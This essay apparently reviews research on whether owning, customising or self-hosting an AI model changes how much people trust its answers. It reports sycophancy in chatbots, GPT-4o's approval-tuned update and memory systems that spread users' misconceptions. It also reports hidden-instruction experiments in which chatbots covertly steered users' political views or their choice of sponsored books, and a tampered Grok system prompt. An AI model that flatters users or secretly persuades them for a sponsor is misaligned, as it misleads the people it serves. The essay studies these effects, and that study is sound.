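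Norton and colleagues then gave 118 people small Lego sets, in pairs, and asked them to bid on their own set and their partner's.

| What people did with the sets | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received them ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built them | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built them, then took them apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

The gap between the two bids was statistically significant only for people who had built their sets and left them standing. People who took theirs apart had handled the pieces for longer, so time and contact don't explain the result. Finishing the job seems to matter. In a final experiment with 39 people, those who completed an IKEA box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early bid 59 cents.

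If people value AI models the way they value Lego, downloading a model that somebody else made shouldn't do much to raise its owner's opinion of it. Getting a difficult installation to work might raise it more, but giving up on one after hours of errors probably wouldn't raise it at all.

But people can value an object they made without trusting it. A man who pays extra for a box he assembled may still not put anything heavy in it. Bids measure only how much people want a thing, so to find out whether they would also believe an adviser they built, researchers have to study things that can be right or wrong.

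### Training an AI to play Tetris

Dalangin and colleagues had people train an AI to play Tetris, the game in which players stack falling blocks to complete lines. For up to 20 minutes, participants watched the AI place each block and could press a key to encourage or discourage it. The analysis covered 355 people for the usual game and 349 for a harder version with vertical lines. The researchers then had every trained AI place 1,000 blocks and counted its points.

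The researchers measured the gain in trust by asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, how trustworthy they found AI before the training and how trustworthy they found their own AI afterwards. People who gained more trust were also more satisfied with their AI's final performance (the correlations were 0.50 for the usual game and 0.66 for the harder one), but the gain in trust had no significant link to how many points the AI scored. People's trust therefore followed how well they thought the AI played rather than its score.

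The experiment was not a fair test of calibration, so this result doesn't show that people calibrate their trust poorly. The researchers had done most of the work beforehand and deliberately left people little room to make the AI better or worse, so there were few real differences in quality for people's trust to reflect. The two trust questions were also about different things. Someone may distrust AI in general because of faked videos or lost jobs, and still trust a program to stack blocks.

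The experiment also doesn't show that people trust an AI more because they trained it, since nobody used one that somebody else had trained. The researchers only asked people whether they would choose their own AI or a pre-trained one. In the usual game, trust rose by 1.24 points among those who chose their own and by 0.53 among the rest. In the harder version, it rose by 0.70 in the first group and fell by 0.41 in the second. But people who think their AI plays well have reason to trust it and to choose it, whoever trained it. Dalangin and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a comparison group to show that the training mattered.

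### Naming and designing an assistant

Other experiments did assign some people to personalise an AI and others not to. In *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026), 710 people imagined shopping with an AI recommendation agent. Those who had named the agent rated it about a quarter of a point more credible, on a seven-point scale, than those whose agent had no name. This small difference may come from how the researchers cleaned their data. They removed people who had typed a name very quickly or typed nonsense, so only the naming group lost its least attentive members.

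In a second experiment, with 766 people, some also described the agent's appearance and personality. This raised the agent's credibility among people who felt little or moderate ownership of it, but not among those who felt the most. The paper suggests that people who already feel an AI is theirs have little to gain from customising it. That could be right, but the researchers measured feelings of ownership after the customising. Someone who invents a personality for an agent and still doesn't feel it is theirs is probably unusual, and so is someone who feels they own an agent they have never changed. We can't learn much about the effect of ownership by comparing such people. Participants also reported only what they would do, such as whether they would follow the recommendation, and not what they did.

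Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, had 162 people chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. People who had an image model draw the chatbot's picture from their own description felt more rapport with the chatbot than people who picked a ready-made picture (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5), but not significantly more than people who had no picture. The pictures had no significant effect on trust. Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, found that people felt more empathy for a robot after assembling it, but they also cite an earlier study in which customising a chatbot had no direct effect on trust.

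Making or designing a machine seems to affect people's feelings about it more reliably than their trust in it. Even the warmer feelings may depend on how the work goes. Tsumura and Yamada describe research in which people thought better of a robot they had set up themselves, partly because they felt ownership and accomplishment, but the trouble of setting it up lowered their opinion of it.

### Forgiving mistakes

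Ownership might matter more after a tool fails. Song, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure*, ran an experiment in which a chatbot made a mistake. People who had customised it felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving, according to the summary in Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), *I wanted it to feel more personal*. This resembles Dietvorst's finding that people who could change a model's forecasts kept their confidence in it after learning about its errors.

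Forgiving a mistake is different from missing one, since people can forgive only the mistakes they notice. A subscriber might forgive her chatbot for giving the wrong dose of ibuprofen and check every dose from then on. Her forgiveness would be a problem if she instead treated the error as a one-off and trusted the chatbot as much as before. To find out which happens, an experiment would have to record whether people who forgive one wrong answer accept the next.

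### What people say about assistants they have customised

Skjuve and colleagues surveyed 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customised an AI in a lasting way, such as by writing standing instructions. Nearly two thirds had customised ChatGPT or another OpenAI service, so the evidence applies more to customers than to people who host their own models. The respondents were also a minority, as 858 of the 1,071 people who began the survey could not say for certain that they had ever customised an AI in this way.

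Most users wanted a more useful assistant, but 24% wanted one they could trust more, and some of these hoped to spend less time checking its answers. One told the assistant to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources. Another reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent". Several felt more confident in the answers because they had set the assistant's tone, values, sources or limits.

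Their confidence may have been justified, but the survey did not test the assistants' accuracy. Skjuve and colleagues point out that a better-behaved system is not necessarily more accurate. An assistant that can search the web may look for sources when its user tells it to check. Without a search tool, it can only review its own answer, and the user may not be able to tell from its confident reply whether it searched.

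About a fifth of the 169 told their assistant to be blunt, to point out weak arguments and to correct them when they were wrong. One complained that recent models praised everything the user did and that instructions to stop had not worked well. These people were customising the assistant to try to protect their judgment, which doesn't fit the idea that owners only want to admire what they have made. This could still backfire, because someone who asks for criticism and receives none may take that as a sign that their plan is sound, when the model has merely missed the flaw or ignored the instruction.

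Skjuve and colleagues use the term *pseudo-autonomy* for when people feel they are shaping an AI while its provider still controls important parts of its behaviour. The provider decides what users can customise and adds its own instructions and safety limits, so users may struggle to tell which behaviour comes from their settings. If the subscriber asks her chatbot to be careful about medicines and it then tells her to see a pharmacist about ibuprofen, she may credit her instruction, although the chatbot might have said the same without it.

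The man with the laptop has more real control, but he can make the same mistake if he thinks his instructions made the model cautious when its developers trained it to be. Either of them could check by removing the instruction and asking again.

Some people customise an assistant without falling for this. One participant said that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system."

### Software that people wrote themselves

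Long before office workers could customise chatbots, they built their own tools, mostly spreadsheets. McGill, Hobbs and colleagues (1998), in *User Satisfaction as a Measure of Success in End User Application Development*, asked 40 business students to rate a spreadsheet they had built for a course and one that another student had built for the same task. On average they gave their own 45.88 points out of 60 and the other student's 39.98, and one wrote on the questionnaire, "This is my spreadsheet, of course I think it's good".

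The students also thought their own spreadsheets were more accurate (7.38 against 6.80 out of 10), which is closer to a measure of belief. This difference is less certain than the others and was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test.

Two later studies suggest that builders are poor judges of their own work. McGill (1999), in *System quality, user satisfaction and end user development*, found that people were more satisfied with better applications when somebody else had built them, but not when they had built the applications themselves. McGill (2002), in *User-developed applications*, compared builders' ratings with those of independent experts and concluded that inexperienced builders may wrongly think their applications are very good.

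None of this tested whether people did worse work with a tool they overrated. McGill (2004), in *The Effect of End User Development on End User Success*, did test people's work, and the result favours the builders. Each of 159 people, aged 14 to 77, built a spreadsheet to compare car rental prices. They used it to answer ten questions, such as which company was cheapest for a six-day trip of 1,500 kilometres, and answered ten similar questions with a spreadsheet built by someone who knew about as much about spreadsheets as they did.

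As in 1998, people preferred their own spreadsheet. They rated its quality about 17% higher and were about 22% more satisfied with it. But they also answered an average of 4.43 questions correctly with it, compared with 3.47 with the other person's. McGill concluded that their higher opinion was appropriate. A spreadsheet can work better for its builder than for anyone else, because the builder knows where everything is and how to change it. People may also have tried harder with their own, since they spent nearly two and a half minutes longer on the questions when using it.

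This is the best evidence against the idea that builders simply fool themselves, but people could do better with their own spreadsheets and still overrate them. They got more than half the questions wrong even with their own, and the averages don't show whether those who thought most highly of their work had good reason to.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage would carry over to a language model. The builder of a spreadsheet wrote every formula and can check the cells to see why a total is wrong. The man with the laptop wrote some instructions for a model whose billions of parameters he did not set and cannot interpret. He may know from experience that it gets dates wrong, but a subscriber can learn the same about her chatbot.

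He would be more like McGill's builders if he made an assistant that answered only from documents he had chosen. He would then know that the leaflet for his blood pressure tablets wasn't among them, so he couldn't rely on a reassuring answer about ibuprofen. Someone who had only used the assistant wouldn't know the leaflet was missing.

### Paying for advice

Spending a lot of money on a model may also make its owner more likely to follow it. *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) reports three experiments on whether people give more weight to advice they pay for. The advice was always an answer that a student had given to the same question in an earlier session (Mind Hacks, *Expensive advice more likely to be followed*, 2008), and participants knew that free and paid advice were equally good. They still gave more weight to advice they had paid for, and even more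 when the price was higher.

According to The Psychologist, Gino attributes the result to the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something to justify what one has already spent on it. Following the advice makes the money feel well spent. A high price can be a reasonable sign of quality in ordinary life, but here participants knew that the price made no difference to the quality of the advice.

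These results warrant caution because researchers have accused Gino of fabricating data in several other papers, an accusation she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #136*, part of a project that records where the data in her papers came from, lists the 2008 paper but has no statement from her about it.

Even if the results hold, they don't separate owners from customers. The subscriber pays every month, while the man might have bought a graphics card to run his model or downloaded it for free onto a laptop he already had. Neither pays for each answer, as Gino's participants did, so paying may lead them to keep using the assistant without making them believe any particular reply. Comparing people with free and paid accounts for the same chatbot would be a better test of the effect of payment than comparing owners with subscribers.

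### Feeling that the answer is one's own

People can also feel that they own what a tool produces, whoever owns the tool. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked 31 people for short stories of 150 to 200 words. Each person wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write three others from prompts of different lengths. They rated how much each story felt like theirs on a scale from 1 to 7.

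| How people produced the story | Average feeling of ownership |
|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Wrote it themselves | 6.29 |

Longer prompts made the stories feel more like people's own, though in a second experiment the effect levelled off once the prompt was about as long as the story. All the AI stories came from the same company's model, so people's sense of owning the text changed while the ownership of the tool stayed the same.

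People's sense of ownership also had some basis. With longer prompts, they supplied more of the plot, and the finished stories were more similar to their prompts. They found writing the longest prompts about as mentally demanding as writing a story alone, so here a stronger sense of ownership went with more thinking.

Advice could be different. Suppose the subscriber types three paragraphs about her back, her tablets and her doctor's worries, and the chatbot repeats most of this in better order before concluding that ibuprofen is fine. She may feel that she worked out the conclusion herself, although it is the only part the chatbot added. Joshi and Vogel's experiments can't show whether people make this mistake, because they used short stories rather than factual advice. If people do, the man with the laptop risks the same mistake whenever he writes a long prompt.

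### What would count against this account

The idea that ownership raises deference would be weakened if builders knew their tools' faults best and acted on that knowledge. Researchers could test this by adapting McGill's 2004 design. People would write instructions for an assistant and spend an hour testing it, then answer questions with that assistant and with one that somebody else had set up. Both assistants would use the same model and have the same number of planted mistakes.

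Suppose each assistant gave 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accepted equally many right answers from both. If they accepted 12 wrong answers from their own assistant and 8 from the other, ownership would have made them easier to mislead. If they accepted 8 from their own and 12 from the other, the result would support Osman's view that tinkering protects people. If they accepted 10 from each, the fondness Norton's builders felt for their boxes would not extend to trust in an adviser's answers.

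Another group could receive an assistant that someone else set up, along with the builder's notes on where it goes wrong. If this group caught as many mistakes as the builders, the protection would come from knowing the assistant's faults, and a subscriber could get the same protection from a good list of them.

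## Does local control change what the assistant tells its user?

Moving a model onto a laptop affects what the assistant tells its user. A company can no longer change the assistant remotely, the owner has more freedom to shape it to his own taste, and the model is usually weaker. If the answers get worse, even someone who checks them carefully can end up with more false beliefs.

### What a provider can change unseen

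The quickest way to change a chatbot's answers is to change the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reports that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. Users noticed the change because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions, so a subtler instruction might have lasted longer.

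A provider can also replace the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they appeared to want to hear. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it hadn't announced the change proactively because it expected the change to be subtle.

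The same update is the nearest documented case of tuning for engagement, although OpenAI was tuning for users' approval rather than to keep them talking. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

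Advertising is more visible. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, so whether subscribers see ads depends on their plan. OpenAI (2026) says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. By September, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, the company was also testing "Sponsored Agents", which let someone who clicks on an ad talk to a chatbot that a business sponsors. None of this is a documented case of a provider secretly taking money to change its answers.

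Outsiders might struggle to detect a provider changing what its assistant tells users. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the responses in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The audit also compared ChatGPT's consumer version with the version OpenAI sells to programmers, which is easier to test in bulk. For the same query, the websites the two versions displayed as sources overlapped by only 12% on average. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since ChatGPT can recommend different products when someone repeats a request. But researchers who test only the programmers' version may not see the answers that consumers get.

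### What stays in a downloaded model

Self-hosting removes some of these influences completely and others only in part.

| Influence on the answers | On a company's service | On the man's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The provider writes them | He writes them, unless his software adds its own |
| Model updates | The provider decides when | He decides when |
| Advertising | Possible | None, unless his software adds it |
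| Tuning for approval | Can continue with each update | No new tuning, but past tuning remains |
| The developer's views and errors | Present | Present |

If a developer released an open-weight model as sycophantic as the April update, withdrawing it would not change the copy on the man's laptop. *Open AI in the Wild* mentions a common worry that open models have no "undo button". That worry is about criminals, but it applies equally to flaws. Still, everyone who downloads a particular file gets the same model, so researchers can test exactly what the man is running.

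Open-weight models steer users about as readily as proprietary ones. In one study, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test on ten open-source models and two of OpenAI's and got a similar result. Someone who runs a model locally is safer from this because no airline writes the model's instructions. Subscribers to a hosted assistant can also protect themselves, since the 2026 study found that a short request for a table could defeat the sponsored recommendations.

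### How far can a provider move its users?

The most realistic test of hidden steering is by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to the app. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

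In one group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only when the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

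Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimated that, in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, as its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

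One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden-argument group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. Among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

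The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they had the chatbot praise social media to some participants. The effect on opinion was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the effect of the hidden arguments.

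People in the hidden-argument group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than people with the ordinary chatbot did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder might therefore persuade more people but lose more customers. The experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a real provider could also train its model to be more persuasive.

Hidden steering works much better when people ask for a recommendation. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a book to keep.

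| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% |

Only 14.6% of people in the last group reported noticing any bias. The warning and labels helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models in the experiment, two of which were open-weight.

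Two differences help reconcile the experiments. In the second, every conversation was about the choice the chatbot was trying to influence, and people had less reason to resist because they were picking a free book rather than defending a political opinion. If the subscriber asks which brand of painkiller to buy, she is in much the same position as the people choosing a book, though neither experiment tested medical advice. If her chatbot slips in a remark about basic income while helping her plan a holiday, the remark will probably have very little effect.

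A provider's power to steer users depends heavily on what they ask. People who often ask what to buy could gain more from self-hosting than people who mainly want protection from political persuasion, who may gain little.

### What owners do to their own models

The man can also bias his model himself without meaning to, for example by telling it who he is. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that deserved some challenge, and measured how often the models went along with it. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while a description of somebody else made little difference.

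The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Because the researchers wrote the messages to elicit this behavior, the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But many people's standing instructions contain such a paragraph about their job, family and opinions.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 people, who each used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice, with and without a summary of what the chatbot had learned about each person. The summary made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4's 33% more sycophantic. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or the open-weight Llama 4 Scout, though Llama 4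 Scout became 25% more sycophantic when it received the conversations themselves.

Memory software can do more damage, because it may store a person's mistake without the correction. Suppose the man remarks that ibuprofen can't affect his blood pressure, and the model tells him that it can. If the software saves only his remark, then next month the model may treat it as a fact about him. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with three memory systems and five models, using invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They counted how often a model replaced a right answer with the one the misconception suggested.

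On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 1.6% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 40.2% of the time when it saw only what the Mem0 system had saved. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8% with the same system. The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. The man's question about ibuprofen may therefore be safer than a question about whether he treated his brother fairly.

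These errors are partly preventable. When the user in the conversation accepted the correction, the error rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Bensal and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by having the memory system save the assistant's side of the conversation. An owner who installs his own memory software can make that change himself, but a subscriber depends on her provider to make it.

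Retraining changes the model itself, unlike instructions or memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, by having another AI model grade its answers for qualities such as supportiveness. The grading rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views". The researchers picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Across these qualities, the trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite qualities. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately more often than their opposites in some cases and less often in others.

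This modest effect comes from a deliberately unfavourable test, which differs from Raffel's idea of training a model on its owner's letters. A model that copies someone's style might also copy his opinions, and he may be slow to question an answer that sounds like him. Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Hypercustomization Capabilities*, warn that customisation of this kind can reinforce people's false beliefs, but they don't measure the effect.

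An owner who never retrains a model may still select for agreement by trying several and keeping his favourite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed a collection of votes by chatbot users, who preferred the more agreeable of two answers 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right, but the gap was wider, at 23 percentage points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

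This evidence doesn't show that open-weight models are generally more sycophantic than hosted ones. Bensal and colleagues found that hosted models resisted better overall, but Jain and colleagues found the largest increases in sycophancy from memory in two hosted models. The particular model seems to matter more than whether it is open. A local model also starts with no memory of its owner, who can avoid most of these problems by not adding any.

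Personalisation may affect the answers more than it affects people's opinion of the assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Both the man and the subscriber could come to think highly of their assistants just by using them every day.

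### The accuracy gap

Most people who move to a local model also give up some accuracy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models for a single high-end gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models anywhere. It warned that the gap might be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. These are some of the scores it collected:

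| Model | Where it can run | Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's servers | 85% | 87% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | A gaming graphics card | 74% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Many ordinary laptops | 61% | 74% |

All of these models have since been overtaken, but a gap remains. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models of any size four months behind the best closed ones. Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so the gap for home hardware is probably longer. In his talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months a model running on one gaming card would match GLM 5.2, a leading open model of the time. He has a commercial interest in local AI, and hosted models will presumably have improved by then too.

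To see what the gap could mean for beliefs, multiply the number of wrong answers by the share of them that a person accepts. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers accepted | False beliefs per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber, hosted model | 5 | 60% | 3 |
| Owner, local model | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Owner who breaks even | 12 | 25% | 3 |

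The owner in the second row is more sceptical than the subscriber but has twice as many false beliefs. To have as few as she does, he would have to accept only a quarter of his model's wrong answers, or 21% if sycophancy raised the number of wrong answers from 12 to 14.

The example may overstate how many more errors local models make. It assumes 2.4 times as many as the hosted model, but on the MMLU-Pro scores above, EXAONE made only about 1.4 times as many as GPT-5 (18 against 13). If the subscriber accepts 60% of the hosted model's wrong answers, EXAONE's owner would break even by accepting 43% of his model's. With the laptop-sized model, which made twice as many errors as GPT-5, he would break even at 30%. Test scores are only a rough guide, since everyday questions are often easy enough for both models to answer correctly.

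Shaw and Nave's experiment suggests that becoming that much more sceptical is hard. Payment and feedback together reduced the share of wrong answers that people followed by about 28%. The same proportional cut would take an owner from following 60% of wrong answers to 43%, just enough to break even with the gaming-card model but too little with the laptop one. There is no evidence that owning a model has nearly that large an effect.

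Steering could reverse this result. In the invented example, the provider would have to add 5 false or misleading answers to every 100 before the subscriber had as many false beliefs as the owner, assuming she accepted 60% of those too. That would be a lot of interference across everything she asks about, but it would be much less remarkable if she used the chatbot mainly for shopping and sellers could pay to influence its recommendations.

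## Is a belief more one's own when it comes from one's own machine?

If his model is weaker than hers, the man with the laptop may end up with more false beliefs than the subscriber. He could reply that at least they are his own. People who favour local models seldom set this argument out in full, but it might go like this:

1. A belief is someone's own if they reached it by their own judgment, without taking somebody else's word for it.
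2. The subscriber takes somebody else's word when she believes her chatbot.
3. The man doesn't take somebody else's word when he believes a model he owns and controls, because the model is his.
4. So what he learns from his model is more his own than what she learns from her chatbot.

### Believing on authority

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) rejects the first premise, arguing that believing something on authority can be part of governing oneself. She adapts the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of obeying authorities. In her version, when someone treats a source as an authority, the fact that the source believes something replaces their other reasons for or against believing it, which philosophers call pre-emption. Zagzebski thinks a person should defer in this way when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the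 source than by trying to work out the answer themselves.

Suppose the subscriber thinks carefully and concludes that her chatbot is far more reliable than she is about how medicines interact. On Zagzebski's account, she should then believe its answers about ibuprofen and set her own hunches aside. She would be deferring on her own judgment. The same goes for the man. Ownership makes no difference because each is comparing the source's reliability with their own.

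Other philosophers think an expert's word is one piece of evidence among others, though a weighty one. Lange defends a version of this view for AI. Defenders of pre-emption argue that if a source is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate. Critics reply that the source may have overlooked something you know.

A small calculation shows how much separates the two views. Suppose the man gets 70% of yes-or-no questions about medicines right, his model gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If he pre-empts, he is 90% confident in everything the model tells him. If he also counts his own opinion as evidence, his confidence in the model's answer depends on whether they agree:

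when they agree: (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 95%

when they disagree: (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

He believes the model either way, but he might check the leaflet if the chance of a mistake were one in five and not if it were one in ten. The calculation may also explain why Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks pre-emption has especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. The man would discard good reasons of his own and be less sure of a true answer than he should be.

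Arnon Keren, a philosopher who accepts pre-emption, points out that people can also suspend judgment when they disagree with an expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that people do best to follow the expert in this as well. This advice works with a doctor who admits to being unsure, but less well with AI systems, which, as Lange notes, show no hesitation or self-doubt.

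Lange thinks people should defer by default to a system with a proven record, but hold back in four situations: the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the person knows something the system probably didn't consider. The doctor's old warning about painkillers would give either the man or the subscriber a reason to hold back. Lange also thinks that few current AI systems deserve this default deference, though some narrow systems for reading medical images come close.

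So the first premise is too strict. Someone can take another's word and still be thinking for themselves, as long as they have good reason to trust the source.

### What counts as good grounds?

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't assess. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

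Owning the machine is not on the list. If the man sold his laptop to the subscriber, the model would be as accurate for her as it was for him.

Some of Goldman's tests are hard to apply to a language model, whoever owns it. He thinks a novice can learn something by watching which expert answers the other's objections, but he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that a witness has been well coached. Language models reply quickly and smoothly about almost anything. Agreement can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their numbers add nothing to his credibility. Similarly, if the man checks his model's answer with a second model that learned from the first one's output, the second model's agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

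Local control helps more with interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A provider that sells advertising has a similar interest in what its chatbot recommends, but it can't change the model on the man's laptop.

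But a source with nothing to gain can still be wrong. Elsewhere in his paper, Goldman imagines hearing a sophisticated mathematical claim from a nine-year-old. The child has no conflict of interest, but that is no reason to believe the claim. Goldman says a novice should favour the unbiased expert when there is no other basis for choosing. A large hosted model is usually more accurate than a small local one, which gives the user another basis for choosing between them.

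Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. A novice can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. If the astronomers keep being right, people can conclude that they are experts without understanding how they make their predictions.

A track record is also useful only if the source stays the same, and the man's model does if he leaves it alone. Suppose he checks 50 of its answers, chosen at random from the kinds of question he usually asks, and finds no mistakes. A model that got 6% of such questions wrong would pass this test only about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). If the subscriber runs the same test but her provider replaces the model halfway through, only the last 25 answers are evidence about the new one. A model with the same error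 rate would pass 25 checks about 21% of the time. She could avoid this problem without owning the model if her provider promised to keep one version unchanged.

Neither of them can check everything, though, and people can most easily build a track record on the questions for which they least need an expert. If the man's back stops hurting, he learns that ibuprofen relieves pain, which he already knew. He would need a monitor to find out what it does to his blood pressure, and one person might never experience a rare side effect.

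### Whose word is it?

The second premise assumes that a chatbot's answer is somebody's word. Sparrow (2025) claims in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. On this view, self-hosting may even make a belief harder to justify. A company could take responsibility for what its chatbot tells the subscriber, although it may refuse. Only the man himself could take responsibility for the answers on the laptop, and he can't sensibly vouch for a claim about his kidneys that he hasn't checked.

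Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. The usual objection is that an authority has to know or understand things, and that language models can't do either because they have no beliefs. Rico Hauswald (2025) would change the definition. In his view, people can defer to a language model by treating its outputs as indicators of the truth, if they are reliably related to it. Zagzebski had already accepted that a satellite navigation system can be an authority in a limited sense, though she thinks authority is stronger when it involves trust between people.

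In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues against Hauswald that language models are "bullshit machines", which produce claims without regard for whether they are true, and that they can't take responsibility for what they produce. In the title of a reply published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in 2026, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question seems fair, since people reasonably believe thermometers, which have no regard for the truth either, but it doesn't answer the argument about responsibility.

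Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have real expertise, however accurate their predictions are. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they grant AI systems at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, are more generous. They think an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories of "scientific instrument" and "expert" may overlap for AI.

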